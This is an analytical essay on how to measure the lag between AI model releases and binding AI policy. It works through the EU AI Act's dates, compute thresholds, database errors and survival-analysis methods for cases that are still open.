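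Full enforcement will come later than January. Until 2030 the attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to correct a violation that can be corrected, so the first ordinary case is unlikely before March 2027. Crenshaw (2026) reports in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the attorney general's office has also said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that such a statement does not bind the office and asks for at least twelve more months. The Chamber represents the businesses that would have to comply, but it is right that nobody can tell from the text of the law when working enforcement will start.

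A national policy can be revoked just as easily. President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release. Among other things, it required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. A dataset that records only first adoptions would show an American lag of eleven months but omit the revocation.

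Biden signed the order 16 months before the release of Grok-3, the first known model of that size, so the order looks even more timely when measured from that model. But Trump revoked it the month before the release, so it was no longer in force when the public could first use a model that large. It may still have had some effect on models of this size, because the duty also covered training runs in progress.

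The remedy is to record when each policy ended and report the share of time since T that it was in force. Biden's order was in force for 448 of the 1,466 days from ChatGPT's release to 5 December 2026, or 31%. The duties in Colorado's two Acts were in force for none of those days.

Counting policies makes repeals harder to see. On 23 January 2025 Trump signed a second order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which Stanford HAI includes among the year's major policy events. A database that logs it as a new AI policy will show American activity rising just as the main federal rule disappeared. Colorado's Act, its postponement and its replacement would likewise add three enacted laws to a count, though no duty had taken effect.

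### Bills, declarations and laws without duties

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development (*Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*, Reason, November 2026). The bill has not become law. If bills counted as policy events, Congress would have a negative lag on superintelligence, because nobody is known to have built it yet.

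Two members of Congress can introduce a bill without anyone else's support, so the date of its introduction shows little about what the government will do. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI policy*, a hand-compiled chronology, dates the Algorithmic Accountability Act to its introduction in the House of Representatives in April 2019. That was more than three years before ChatGPT's release, but the bill had not become law in 2024.

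Declarations raise a similar difficulty. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Next Web reported that month, in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, that the signers promise outside testing "where appropriate" but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. A government that signs has acknowledged the problem, so the declaration can end a recognition lag, but it cannot end a response lag because it is not binding.

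Even a statute may contain no rule for AI developers. Stanford HAI lists Montana's Right to Compute Act of April 2025 among the notable state laws on AI, but the Act protects the right to own and use computing resources from government restriction. Japan's AI law of 2025 mainly promotes research and sets up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister. A coder who reads only titles would count both laws as governance catching up with the technology. A study therefore needs to record whether each law places a duty on anyone who builds or uses AI.

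### Old laws that already apply

On 30 March 2023, 120 days after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data. It acted under the GDPR, which had applied since May 2018. The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access from Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding privacy notices, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and an age check. In December 2024 the authority announced a fine of €15 million, which OpenAI challenged in court.

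A coder who counts only laws written for AI will miss measures like the authority's order, which came four months after ChatGPT's release. Stanford HAI dates Italy's AI law, the first by an EU member state, to 17 September 2025, 34 months after the release. Counting the GDPR would make the lag negative, because it predates ChatGPT.

Of these, the order is the best choice for P. The GDPR's date shows only that a usable law existed, and in 2018 few people could have said how it would apply to a chatbot. The order is a government action with a specific date, directed at this technology, and it changed what the company did. But it dealt with privacy and children's access, and would not have helped against fraud or cyberattacks. A study should therefore say which problem a policy event addresses, and report actions under old law separately from new AI laws.

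Colorado also appears to have more AI policy under this approach. The state's privacy law, in force since July 2023, lets people opt out of some automated profiling that affects loans, housing, insurance or jobs, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out. A separate Colorado law covers insurers' use of algorithms. Binding rules therefore already applied to some of what the two AI Acts were meant to regulate.

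Regulators can also add new rules under old laws. California's privacy law contained little more than a placeholder on automated decisions until regulators wrote detailed rules, which Zweifel-Keegan says take effect on 1 January 2027. Dating the policy by the statute would place it years too early.

### What the databases contain

Four collections are the obvious places to look for dates.

*The OECD.AI Policy Navigator*, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, covers more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. National officials supply much of the content, so coverage depends on how diligent they are. The entries go well beyond policy in the usual sense. They include Canada's national AI strategy of June 2026, but also a Turkish accounting platform, a tool that marks school exams, British software for transcribing meetings and a municipal ordinance from Escobar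 in Argentina. Using each country's first entry as P could therefore mean recording the date of a ministry's software purchase instead of a policy.

Stanford HAI's AI Index counts enacted laws, using data from Digital Policy Alert, an independent tracker. It finds none in the G20 countries in 2016 and 11 in 2025. Over the decade, it counts 25 in the United States and 17 in South Korea. The index counts a large law with many AI provisions only once, and it counts US state laws separately, with 150 in 2025 alone.

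The G20 count of laws makes China, one of the quickest regulators in the world, look like one of the least active. China has just one law in the count, probably because its agencies issue most of its AI rules. However, the same chapter lists China's mandatory labelling rules for AI-generated content among the main events of 2025.

The Index has also changed its method. The 2023 edition searched the legislation of 127 countries for the phrase "artificial intelligence" and found one law in 2016 and 37 in 2022. One of its examples was a Philippine act that set up an education commission and mentioned AI among the changes schools face. The 2026 edition covers only the G20, and Stanford HAI warns that its numbers may differ from the previous year's. Combining figures from different editions could therefore make a change in method look like a change in lawmaking.

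AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It includes only documents that deal directly and substantively with AI, not those that mention it in passing, and its annotators separate the AI provisions from larger laws. It covers bills and lapsed documents as well as laws in force, and labels each one's status. Its coverage is heavily American. The main date in each record is that of the latest activity, so using it would overstate the lag for a law that has changed since it was passed.

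The fourth is the database behind the Igarapé Institute's *Governance Gaps* (2025). This Brazilian think tank collected 734 policy instruments from 78 countries and regional organisations up to the end of 2024. The instruments include the principles of private companies and charities, and only 12 are laws. About half the entries come from the OECD's collection, so agreement between the two is only weak evidence that either is accurate.

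| Database | Contents | Who enters the records | Date recorded | Largest omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD.AI Policy Navigator | Strategies, rules, programmes and government AI tools | Largely national officials | Start year | Whatever officials do not submit |
| AI Index | Enacted AI laws in the G20 | Digital Policy Alert's staff | Year of enactment | Agency rules and countries outside the G20 |
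| AGORA | Laws, bills, rules and standards directly about AI | CSET's annotators | Day of latest activity | Much of the world outside the US |
| Igarapé Institute | Public and private instruments, mostly non-binding | The institute's researchers | Year of publication | Everything after 2024 |

None of them would show that Italy acted under the GDPR within four months, because they collect documents about AI, not decisions made under older laws.

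### Errors in the records

A year is too coarse a date for measuring lags. South Korea passed its Act on 26 December 2024 and brought it into force 13 months later, but a dataset that records only years would show 2024 and 2026, a gap of two years. Even exact dates may refer to different stages. Timelines Wiki's single date column lists when California's privacy law was signed, when the GDPR began to apply, when the EU AI Act was proposed and when China's rules on recommendation algorithms came into force, so lags calculated from it would not be comparable. It also misdates the GDPR as 5 May 2018 instead of 25 May.

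One law can appear as several records. Digital Policy Alert splits Colorado's 2026 Act by type of requirement, with separate entries for non-discrimination, design, employment and users' rights. The non-discrimination entry, *Colorado Governor signed Act concerning the use of automated decision-making technology*, has two dates marked "adopted", one for the legislature's vote and one for the governor's signature. This detail helps in measuring a lag because each stage has its own date, but it would inflate a simple count. Updates would also inflate the count. Timelines Wiki gives the revised national strategies of Finland and Germany their own rows, as if they were new policies.

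Categories can also be inconsistent. Digital Policy Alert's *Signed Bill for an Act Concerning Consumer Protections* classes Colorado's 2024 Act as national, while the tracker classes the 2026 Act as subnational. A researcher who filtered for national laws would keep the repealed Act and lose its replacement. Searching titles for "artificial intelligence" would have the same result, because the new Act's title refers to "automated decision-making technology". Even a search of full texts would miss the GDPR, which does not contain the phrase "artificial intelligence".

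Many records are also out of date. Tech Policy Press' tracker entry *Colorado Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* still gave 17 May 2024 as its last update two years later, although the legislature had since postponed the Act. Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026) appeared 25 days after Governor Polis had signed the repeal of the 2024 Act. Even the law firm Lathrop GPM dates that signature to 20 May, six days late. A study of a few dozen laws can avoid such errors by checking every date against the official record.

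Missing policies are harder to detect. The number of new instruments in the Igarapé data falls from 98 in 2023 to 77 in 2024, and the Igarapé Institute warns that the drop may reflect outdated sources. New instruments also fell from a peak of 130 in 2019 to 60 by 2021. Some of that decline is probably due to missing entries, because three of the institute's sources are lists of ethics guidelines that ended between September 2019 and April 2020, and those lists contributed to as many as 37% of the entries from richer countries.

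Language also biases comparisons between countries. The institute's example search terms are in English, such as a country's name followed by "AI policy". Such searches are likely to find a policy later, or not at all, if a government published it only in Portuguese or Amharic, which makes the country look slower than it was. Late entry of policies also distorts the results for recent years. When the newest policies are missing, the newest models seem to have had no response, and the lag appears to be growing even if governments are reacting as fast as before.

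## Working out a lag: the EU AI Act as an example

The EU AI Act is a convenient worked example because its dates are public, it puts duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, and it contains a compute threshold. Five of its dates could serve as the policy event and three OpenAI releases as the technical event, which gives fifteen different lags.

### Checking the dates

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law of this kind. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, then each adopt a position and negotiate a shared text. European Sources Online's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2024) dates the Commission's proposal to 21 April 2021, the Council's position to 6 December 2022 and Parliament's to 14 June 2023.

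European Sources Online dates the political agreement to 9 December 2023, but Lewis Silkin's *EU reaches provisional agreement on AI Act* (2023) puts it late in the evening of 8 December. The late hour probably explains the difference. The table below uses 8 December. Parliament approved the text in March 2024 and the Council in May. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, 20 days after its publication.

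The duties came later still, on the timetable set by Article 113 (current wording in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*). The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, except for the article on fines, which did not apply until the Act's general date of application, 2 August 2026.

The Commission's AI Office started enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August, as planned (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The office can request information, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). But it may not have enough staff to use these powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office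 Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

On the technical side, OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020, released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The table gives the lag in days, L = P − T, for each combination.

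| Counted from | Proposal (21 Apr 2021) | Political agreement (8 Dec 2023) | Entry into force (1 Aug 2024) | Duties for general-purpose models (2 Aug 2025) | Enforcement of those duties (2 Aug 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (28 May 2020) | 328 | 1,289 | 1,526 | 1,892 | 2,257 |
| ChatGPT (30 Nov 2022) | −588 | 373 | 610 | 976 | 1,341 |
| GPT-4 (14 Mar 2023) | −692 | 269 | 506 | 872 | 1,237 |

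Measured from ChatGPT's release, the Act came between 19 months early and 44 months late, depending on the policy date used. Across all the models, the range is 23 months early to 74 months late. In this table, the choice of policy date affects the lag more than the choice of model does. Moving from the first column to the last adds 1,929 days, while moving from GPT-4 to GPT-3 adds 1,020.

Even the sign of the lag in the GPT-3 row depends on what counts as a release. OpenAI at first gave developers access to GPT-3 through a waiting list, which it dropped on 18 November 2021. If that day counts as the release, the proposal came seven months early instead of eleven months late.

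An observer can narrow the range by specifying what a response has to achieve. Under Liu's test, a changed obligation counts only if someone can enforce it. This rules out the proposal and the political agreement, which imposed no obligations on companies. If the complaint is that companies could release chatbots without any duties written for general-purpose models, the best single figure in the table is 976 days, or 32 months, from the release of ChatGPT to the start of those duties.

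But that figure holds only for new models. *Article 111*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives developers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. All three rows of the table concern such models. For the model behind the original ChatGPT, the lag to a binding deadline would be 1,706 days, or 56 months, though the deadline may not matter if OpenAI has withdrawn the model by then. A study should therefore state whether it measures the lag to the date the law covered new models of a given kind or to the date it covered the particular model whose release marks the start of the lag.

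### What the 2026 amendments postponed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the general date of application. It mainly delays the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which the Act subjects to strict requirements because of what people use them for.

For high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than before. The European Union says it delayed the duties because the technical standards companies need were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise them.

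The amendments did not change the dates in the table. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) confirms that they do not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models. Someone who reads only that the EU "delayed the AI Act" could therefore mistakenly add 16 months to the lag for those duties.

The same regulation also added to the Act a ban on AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, with effect from 2 December 2026. Developers whose systems could foreseeably produce such material must have reasonable safeguards against it. The EU can legislate quickly when the changes are limited and a deadline is close. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and it entered into force about eight months later, compared with more than 39 months for the original Act.

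### Did the 2021 proposal anticipate ChatGPT?

The two negative lags in the table make sense only if the April 2021 proposal addressed models like ChatGPT, and the evidence on that is mixed.

One reason to count the proposal as a match is that it regulated uses of AI, whatever the underlying technique. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, gives the example of a system that screens job applicants, which could face strict obligations, while a spam filter would not. A company that built its screening tool on a large language model would have faced the same obligations as one that used an older method. The draft of the proposal that the Council of the EU circulated for comment also promised transparency rules for AI systems "intended to interact with natural persons", which describes chatbots well.

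The institutions had also begun to discuss general-purpose AI before ChatGPT came out. The Council's presidency, which rotates among member states, drafts compromise texts. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) records that on 13 May 2022, 201 days before ChatGPT's release, the French presidency proposed new articles extending the Act to general-purpose systems that might have high-risk uses. Uuk therefore calls it incomplete to say that ChatGPT blindsided the negotiators.

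The first argument against a match is that the 2021 text had no chapter on general-purpose models and no compute threshold. Bruegel's *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* calls the proposal a "poor fit" for foundation models, another name for general-purpose models. The proposal sorted each application by its intended use, but a foundation model has many possible uses, and its developer may know few of them. *A law for foundation models* makes the same objection and casts doubt on whether the 2021 design could cover such models at all.

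The proposal's wording also suggests that its drafters had other technologies in mind. The 108-page document contained the word "chatbot" once, according to Reuters' *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI* (2023), and its references to AI-generated content mostly concerned deepfakes. The article setting out its subject matter listed systems that generate images, audio or video, but not text, which is what ChatGPT produced.

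The best evidence against anticipation is a text that the Council's Slovenian presidency circulated on 29 November 2021, a year before ChatGPT. It stated that selling or supplying a general-purpose system should not by itself "trigger any of the requirements or obligations" of the Act (Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces the passage). Its examples of such systems included question answering and translation. The officials responsible for the draft had considered this kind of technology and, at that stage, wanted to leave it out.

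That text could still mark the end of a recognition lag, 550 days after the GPT-3 paper, because it officially acknowledged that general-purpose AI raised a question for the law. The response lag would continue, since the text proposed that developers should have no duties.

The Council of the EU's position of December 2022 shows how dates alone can mislead. *Council of EU: General Approach on AI Act* (2022) announced new provisions on general-purpose AI six days after ChatGPT's release. A dataset would record this as an extraordinarily quick response. But the French draft was more than six months old, and 27 governments could hardly have negotiated a position in response to a product less than a week old. The provisions were also unfinished, since a later implementing act would have specified how the high-risk requirements should apply to general-purpose systems.

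ChatGPT did change the later drafting of the Act. Reuters reported that generative AI had not featured prominently in lawmakers' plans as late as February 2023, but by mid-April members of Parliament were racing to update the text. Parliament's position in June included a separate article on foundation models. In the negotiations late that year, the Council of the EU listed this article and its own on general-purpose systems among the unsettled topics. Those negotiations produced the final chapter on general-purpose models, with its threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

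It helps to match individual duties rather than the whole law. The table below does this for three duties, with each lag counted in days from ChatGPT's release.

| Duty | First formal proposal or position | Lag | Date of application | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | 21 Apr 2021 | −588 | 2 Aug 2026 | 1,341 |
| Meet strict requirements for AI that screens job applicants | 21 Apr 2021 | −588 | 2 Dec 2027 (planned) | 1,828 |
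| Meet duties as the developer of a general-purpose model, whatever its use | 14 Jun 2023 | 196 | 2 Aug 2025 | 976 |

The Commission anticipated the first two duties but not the third, which was the first to apply. Nineteen months before ChatGPT's release, the Commission proposed that chatbots identify themselves, and this duty took effect 44 months after the release. An observer who credits the EU with foresight for proposing it early and one who complains of a long delay may both be right.

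The proposal also gave Parliament and the Council a bill they could amend, a benefit that a negative lag does not capture. Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, point out that lawmakers could add rules for foundation models only because negotiations were still open. They argue that the Act might have been largely ineffective for these models if the models had taken off after it became law.

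A simple comparison gives an upper limit on the time the early proposal saved. If the Commission had first proposed the Act on the day of ChatGPT's release, and the rest of the process had taken as long as it did, the Act would have entered into force in March 2026 instead of August 2024, 588 days later. The true saving was probably smaller, because a bill on general-purpose models alone would have given negotiators less to argue about. On this reading, it is more defensible to say that the early proposal shortened the EU's response to ChatGPT by up to 19 months than to say that the response came 19 months early.

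### The distance between two curves

A second method doesn't require deciding which model a law responded to. Analysts plot one curve showing the largest training compute of any model released by each date, and another showing when a rule began to apply to models at each level of compute. The lag at a given level is the horizontal distance between the curves, in months or years. Analysts use the same method to estimate how far the best open AI models trail the best closed ones.

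For the EU AI Act, the natural threshold to measure from is 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 was the first model to pass it. The Act's extra duties for models of that size began on 2 August 2025, 872 days (29 months) after GPT-4's release. Measured to the start of enforcement instead, the lag is 1,237 days (41 months). By mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models at or above the threshold.

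The 872 days also appear in the GPT-4 row of the first table, but here the law's own threshold determines which model is used, so the method works only for rules that include a compute level.

Another weakness is that legislators choose the threshold, so a government can improve its score by setting a higher one and regulating fewer models. When EU negotiators settled on 10^25 FLOP in late 2023, GPT-4 had been on sale for months, and outside estimates already put its training compute at about that level, as Reuel and Undheim note. A threshold set low enough to include existing models will always have a positive lag. President Biden's executive order used 10^26 FLOP in the same year, before any known model had reached it, so its lag was negative.

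Comparing levels on the same chart can also create a false trend. A rule for models above 10^25 FLOP covers those above 10^26 as well, so the second curve shows the same date at every higher level. Grok-3 passed 10^26 in February 2025, so the lag at that level is only about five and a half months. No known model had reached 10^27 by August 2025, so at that level the rule came first. The lag seems to shrink from 29 months to below zero even though the EU acted only once.

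The lower compute threshold shows the same effect. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* describes Commission guidelines under which a model counts as general-purpose if its developer trained it with more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so the lag at this threshold is at least 1,892 days, or 62 months. That figure applies to the Act's basic duties, such as documentation and a copyright policy, not to the extra duties for the largest models. Finding a trend in the lag requires rules that governments adopted at different times, each measured at its own threshold.

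The EU can change its threshold without passing a new law. Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the Commission amend it through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation. Under the procedure the European Union restated in 2026, Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. A study that uses this method should record such a change as a new policy event, even though a count of laws would not include it.

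### From time to scale

A lag in days does not show how much the technology grew in the meantime. If frontier training compute grows by a factor r each year, then over a lag of L years it grows by

r^L

The duties for general-purpose models began 976 days, or 2.67 years, after ChatGPT came out. With r = 4, frontier models would by then have used about 40 times (4^2.67) as much training compute as at ChatGPT's release. The result is very sensitive to r. Epoch AI's current estimate is 5, with a range from 4 to 6, and the table shows how this affects three of the lags from ChatGPT.

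| Lag from ChatGPT | r = 4 | r = 5 | r = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political agreement, 373 days | 4 times | 5 times | 6 times |
| Duties apply, 976 days | 41 times | 74 times | 120 times |
| Enforcement, 1,341 days | 162 times | 368 times | 719 times |

The choice of r hardly matters for a one-year lag, but it changes the answer by more than a factor of four for the longest lag. Any claim that models grew "a hundredfold" while lawmakers deliberated should therefore include the growth rate used to calculate it.

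Negative lags can also be converted into differences in compute. The proposal came 1.61 years before ChatGPT. If frontier compute grew fivefold a year (r = 5), it would have been about a thirteenth as large at the time of the proposal as at ChatGPT's release. This is a fair measure of how much smaller the largest models were when the Commission was writing its draft.

The formula describes a trend, and the actual compute record can depart from it. Epoch AI estimates that training took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, which xAI released shortly before the EU's duties began. The record therefore grew by a factor of 24 over the 872 days, or about 3.8 per year, where r = 5 would predict a factor of 47. One likely reason is that GPT-4 was unusually large for its date, so growth measured from it looks slow. The observed ratio is better evidence than r^L when both endpoints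 have reasonable estimates, so the formula is most useful when at least one endpoint lacks a reasonable estimate.

The conversion measures size, so a factor of 40 in compute does not mean that models became 40 times as capable or as dangerous.

### What "widening" can mean

People who say the gap between AI and its governance is widening could mean the lag in years, or the ratio or difference between two amounts of compute. These measures don't always change together, even when nothing unusual happens.

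Suppose that frontier compute follows C(t) = C₀ × r^t and that the rules always trail it by L years, so that the rules in force today suit the largest models of L years ago. The ratio between today's frontier and the models that the rules suit is

C(t) / C(t − L) = r^L

which stays the same for ever. The difference is

C(t) − C(t − L) = C(t) × (1 − r^−L)

and this grows by a factor of r every year, along with the frontier itself.

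With r = 4 and a lag of two years, the frontier might stand at 16 units while the rules suit models of 1 unit. A year later the figures are 64 and 4, and a year after that 256 and 16. The lag stays at two years and the frontier is 16 times as large throughout, but the difference grows from 15 units to 60 and then 240. Charts of the same data can therefore look very different and still be accurate, because the curves spread apart on an ordinary vertical axis but are parallel lines on a logarithmic one, where equal distances stand for equal ratios.

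For questions about capability, the ratio is usually the better measure, because performance tends to improve with each multiplication of compute rather than with each fixed amount added. The absolute difference matters more for physical quantities such as electricity demand. A regulator planning for that demand needs to know how many more power stations the next data centres will require, and that number can grow even if the ratio stays constant.

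Faster scaling increases the ratio even if the lag stays constant. The lag and the ratio can also move in opposite directions. If scaling slowed from a factor of 4 a year to a factor of 2, and the lag grew from two years to three, the ratio would fall from 16 to 8.

A fixed threshold needs different treatment. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP stays the same until the Commission changes it, so the frontier moves further above it by every measure except the lag that the EU has already incurred. Grok 4 used about 50 times that much training compute. The growing ratio shows how far models have outgrown those that the negotiators knew, not that more models escape the Act. That could be a reason to revise the duties, if measures that suited GPT-4 no longer suit its successors.

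### Why counts of laws do not measure a lag

People often compare the doubling time of training compute with the number of AI laws, but this can't measure a lag because the two figures have no common unit. For example, compute at the frontier doubles about every five months, while the G20 countries passed no AI laws in 2016 and 11 in 2025. The doubling time is in months and the other figures are counts of laws, so they can't be subtracted to give a lag.

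Comparing the growth rates of laws and compute does not help, because there is no reason laws should multiply as fast as compute. A country that started with one AI law and doubled the number every 5.2 months would have more than a million after nine years. The number of models covered by a single threshold can rise from one to 33 without a legislature passing anything new.

A count would also add one for the Digital Omnibus, as it would for Colorado's postponement, although both laws mainly delayed duties.

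Charts hide the problem by plotting compute and laws on separate vertical axes. Whoever draws the chart chooses both scales, and can make the line for laws start below the line for compute, cross it or stay above it throughout. The point where the lines cross and the gap between them therefore have no meaning.

Policy and model scaling can be compared once both are measured in the same unit. The lag table uses dates, and the two curves use the dates at which models and rules reached a given level of compute. A third option is a share, such as the proportion of newly released models above 10^25 FLOP that have to meet a binding rule somewhere. That proportion would have been zero on the day GPT-4 was released and would have jumped on 2 August 2025, when a binding rule began to apply to every such model that its developer sold in the EU.

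## Unfinished cases, hindsight and small samples

The EU AI Act is only one law, so a general claim about AI governance must be based on lags from many laws, models and countries. Pooling these lags causes new problems because some governments have not acted by the time a study ends and researchers choose their cases with hindsight. The worked examples below use invented lags.

### Cases that are still open

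Suppose a researcher picks six technical events and looks for the first binding rule on each. Four of the events led to a rule, after 5, 9, 24 and 32 months. The other two still have no rule after 30 and 60 months. These two cases are right-censored, meaning that observation stopped before a rule arrived, so the researcher knows only a minimum lag. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) describes the same problem in cancer research, where some patients are still alive when a study closes. Open cases are common in AI policy too. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) reports that 30 national strategies were still in progress when its data were collected.

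Dropping the open cases removes mostly long lags, because the slowest cases are the most likely to be open. Here, the median of the finished cases is 16.5 months, halfway between 9 and 24 months. Failure First's *How long does it take for a government to respond* also drops the open cases and takes the median of the 9 finished ones in a set of 90.

Whatever happens to the two open cases, the third-shortest of the six lags is 24 months and the fourth-shortest is between 30 and 32. The ordinary median of all six must therefore be between 27 and 28 months, so using only the finished cases understates it by more than ten months.

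The error can be much larger. The standard method for open cases comes from a 1958 paper by Kaplan and Meier, *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations*, which includes an example about product testing. Of 100 items tested for two years, 15 survive. Another 1,000 items have been tested for only one year, and 250 have survived so far. Dropping those 250 leaves 850 items, 15 of which lasted two years, so the estimated two-year survival rate is 1.8%. Kaplan and Meier called this "an absurd result", as the first 100 items alone give 15%.

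### A Kaplan–Meier estimate by hand

The Kaplan–Meier method uses each open case for as long as somebody observed it. Each time a rule arrives, the researcher counts the cases that were still open and under observation just before, and works out what share of them remain open. Multiplying these shares together gives the estimated proportion of events that still have no rule after t months:

S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over every month up to t in which a rule arrived

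Here n is the number of cases open and under observation just before that month's rules arrived, and d is the number of rules that arrived that month.

| Month | What happens | Open cases just before | Share that remain open | Estimated proportion without a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Rule arrives | 6 | 5/6 | 0.83 |
| 9 | Rule arrives | 5 | 4/5 | 0.67 |
| 24 | Rule arrives | 4 | 3/4 | 0.50 |
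| 30 | Observation ends | 3 | no change | 0.50 |
| 32 | Rule arrives | 2 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| 60 | Observation ends | 1 | no change | 0.25 |

The case that was open at 30 months counts in the first three steps and then leaves the calculation. The curve stops at month 60 because no observation lasted longer.

The median is 24 months, when the curve reaches 0.50. Because the curve then stays at exactly 0.50 until month 32, some software instead reports the midpoint of the flat stretch, which is 28 months. GraphPad's *Median survival time* and R Documentation's *quantile.survfit* both describe this convention. A study should state which convention it uses, since the two results here differ by four months.

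Six cases leave a great deal of uncertainty under either convention. The estimated proportion without a rule at 24 months is 50%, with a standard error of 20 percentage points by Kaplan and Meier's variance formula, so an approximate 95% interval runs from 10% to 90%. The interval for the median, calculated by the method GraphPad uses, starts at 5 months and has no upper limit.

The method also assumes that a case's lag is unrelated to how long the case was observed. Kaplan and Meier warned that this assumption needs careful checking, and gave the example of a change in surgical technique five years before the analysis, which affects only patients with less than five years of follow-up. The release of ChatGPT may have been a similar change for AI policy. If legislatures have acted faster since then, the later part of the curve comes entirely from older, slower cases. With enough cases, a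 researcher can check this by drawing separate curves for older and newer events.

Researchers can also break the assumption themselves if they stop following a country once its government says it will not legislate, because this removes the cases that were likely to stay open longest.

### When the median is not reached

If only the first two rules had arrived and the other four events were still open at 24, 30, 32 and 60 months, the curve would fall to 0.67 at month 9 and stay there. Because it would never reach 0.50, the researcher would have to report "median not reached".

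A missing median means that too few rules arrived during the study to estimate when half the events would have a rule. Most of the events may still get one later. A missing median is also a poor basis for ranking countries, because a country observed for only 12 months may have no median yet and still be quicker than one with a median of 24 months.

When there is no median time to an event, medical researchers often report the proportion of patients who have or haven't had the event at fixed times. *Outcomes of First-Line PARP Inhibitor Therapy in Ovarian Cancer* gives no median time to progression because the disease had progressed in only 39 of 179 patients. It estimates progression-free survival at 83% at 12 months and 60% at 30 months. A lag study can likewise report the proportion of events with a binding rule after one, two and three years.

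### Apparent acceleration

Recent events can only have short finished lags. Suppose that three models come out every January, and that a government always regulates one after 6 months, one after 18 and one after 30. A study that closes at the end of 2025 would find this:

| Models released in January | Months observed | Finished lags | Average finished lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 48 | 6, 18, 30 | 18 |
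| 2023 | 36 | 6, 18, 30 | 18 |
| 2024 | 24 | 6, 18 | 12 |
| 2025 | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The average falls by two thirds between 2023 and 2025, although the government's behaviour never changes.

Epidemiologists call this right truncation, and it has affected public health decisions. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate, from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, that the average time from infection to symptoms was 3.49 days before correction for truncation and 4.69 days after. The uncorrected figure suggested that a 10-day quarantine would catch 99% of cases, while the corrected one suggested 14 days. *Hospital length of stay for COVID-19 patients* adds that the bias is worse while cases are growing exponentially, because more of them are recent. The number of large AI models has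 also grown quickly, so a pooled sample of lags will tend to contain many recent ones.

The Kaplan–Meier method helps only if the open cases are in the dataset. A researcher who starts from a list of laws and works back to the models will never record a model that has no law. A researcher who starts from the technical events avoids this problem. Where that is impossible, Charniga and colleagues recommend applying a statistical correction and publishing the results both with and without it.

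Another way to test for acceleration is to follow every model for the same length of time after its release. In the table, a third of the models released each year has a rule within 12 months, so there is no trend.

### One law, several lags

If a company releases five models six months apart, and a single law starts to apply to all of them 30 months after the first release, the lags are 30, 24, 18, 12 and 6 months. They fall steadily even though the legislature acted only once. The EU's lag seemed to shrink at higher compute levels in the same way. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape* suggests that the EU AI Act had this effect on the paper's AI data.

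The five lags also make the result look more precise than it is. Treated as independent, they average 18 months, with a standard error of about 4 months. But if the law had started to apply a year later, all five lags would have been a year longer. They therefore amount to a single observation, which is not enough to calculate a margin of error.

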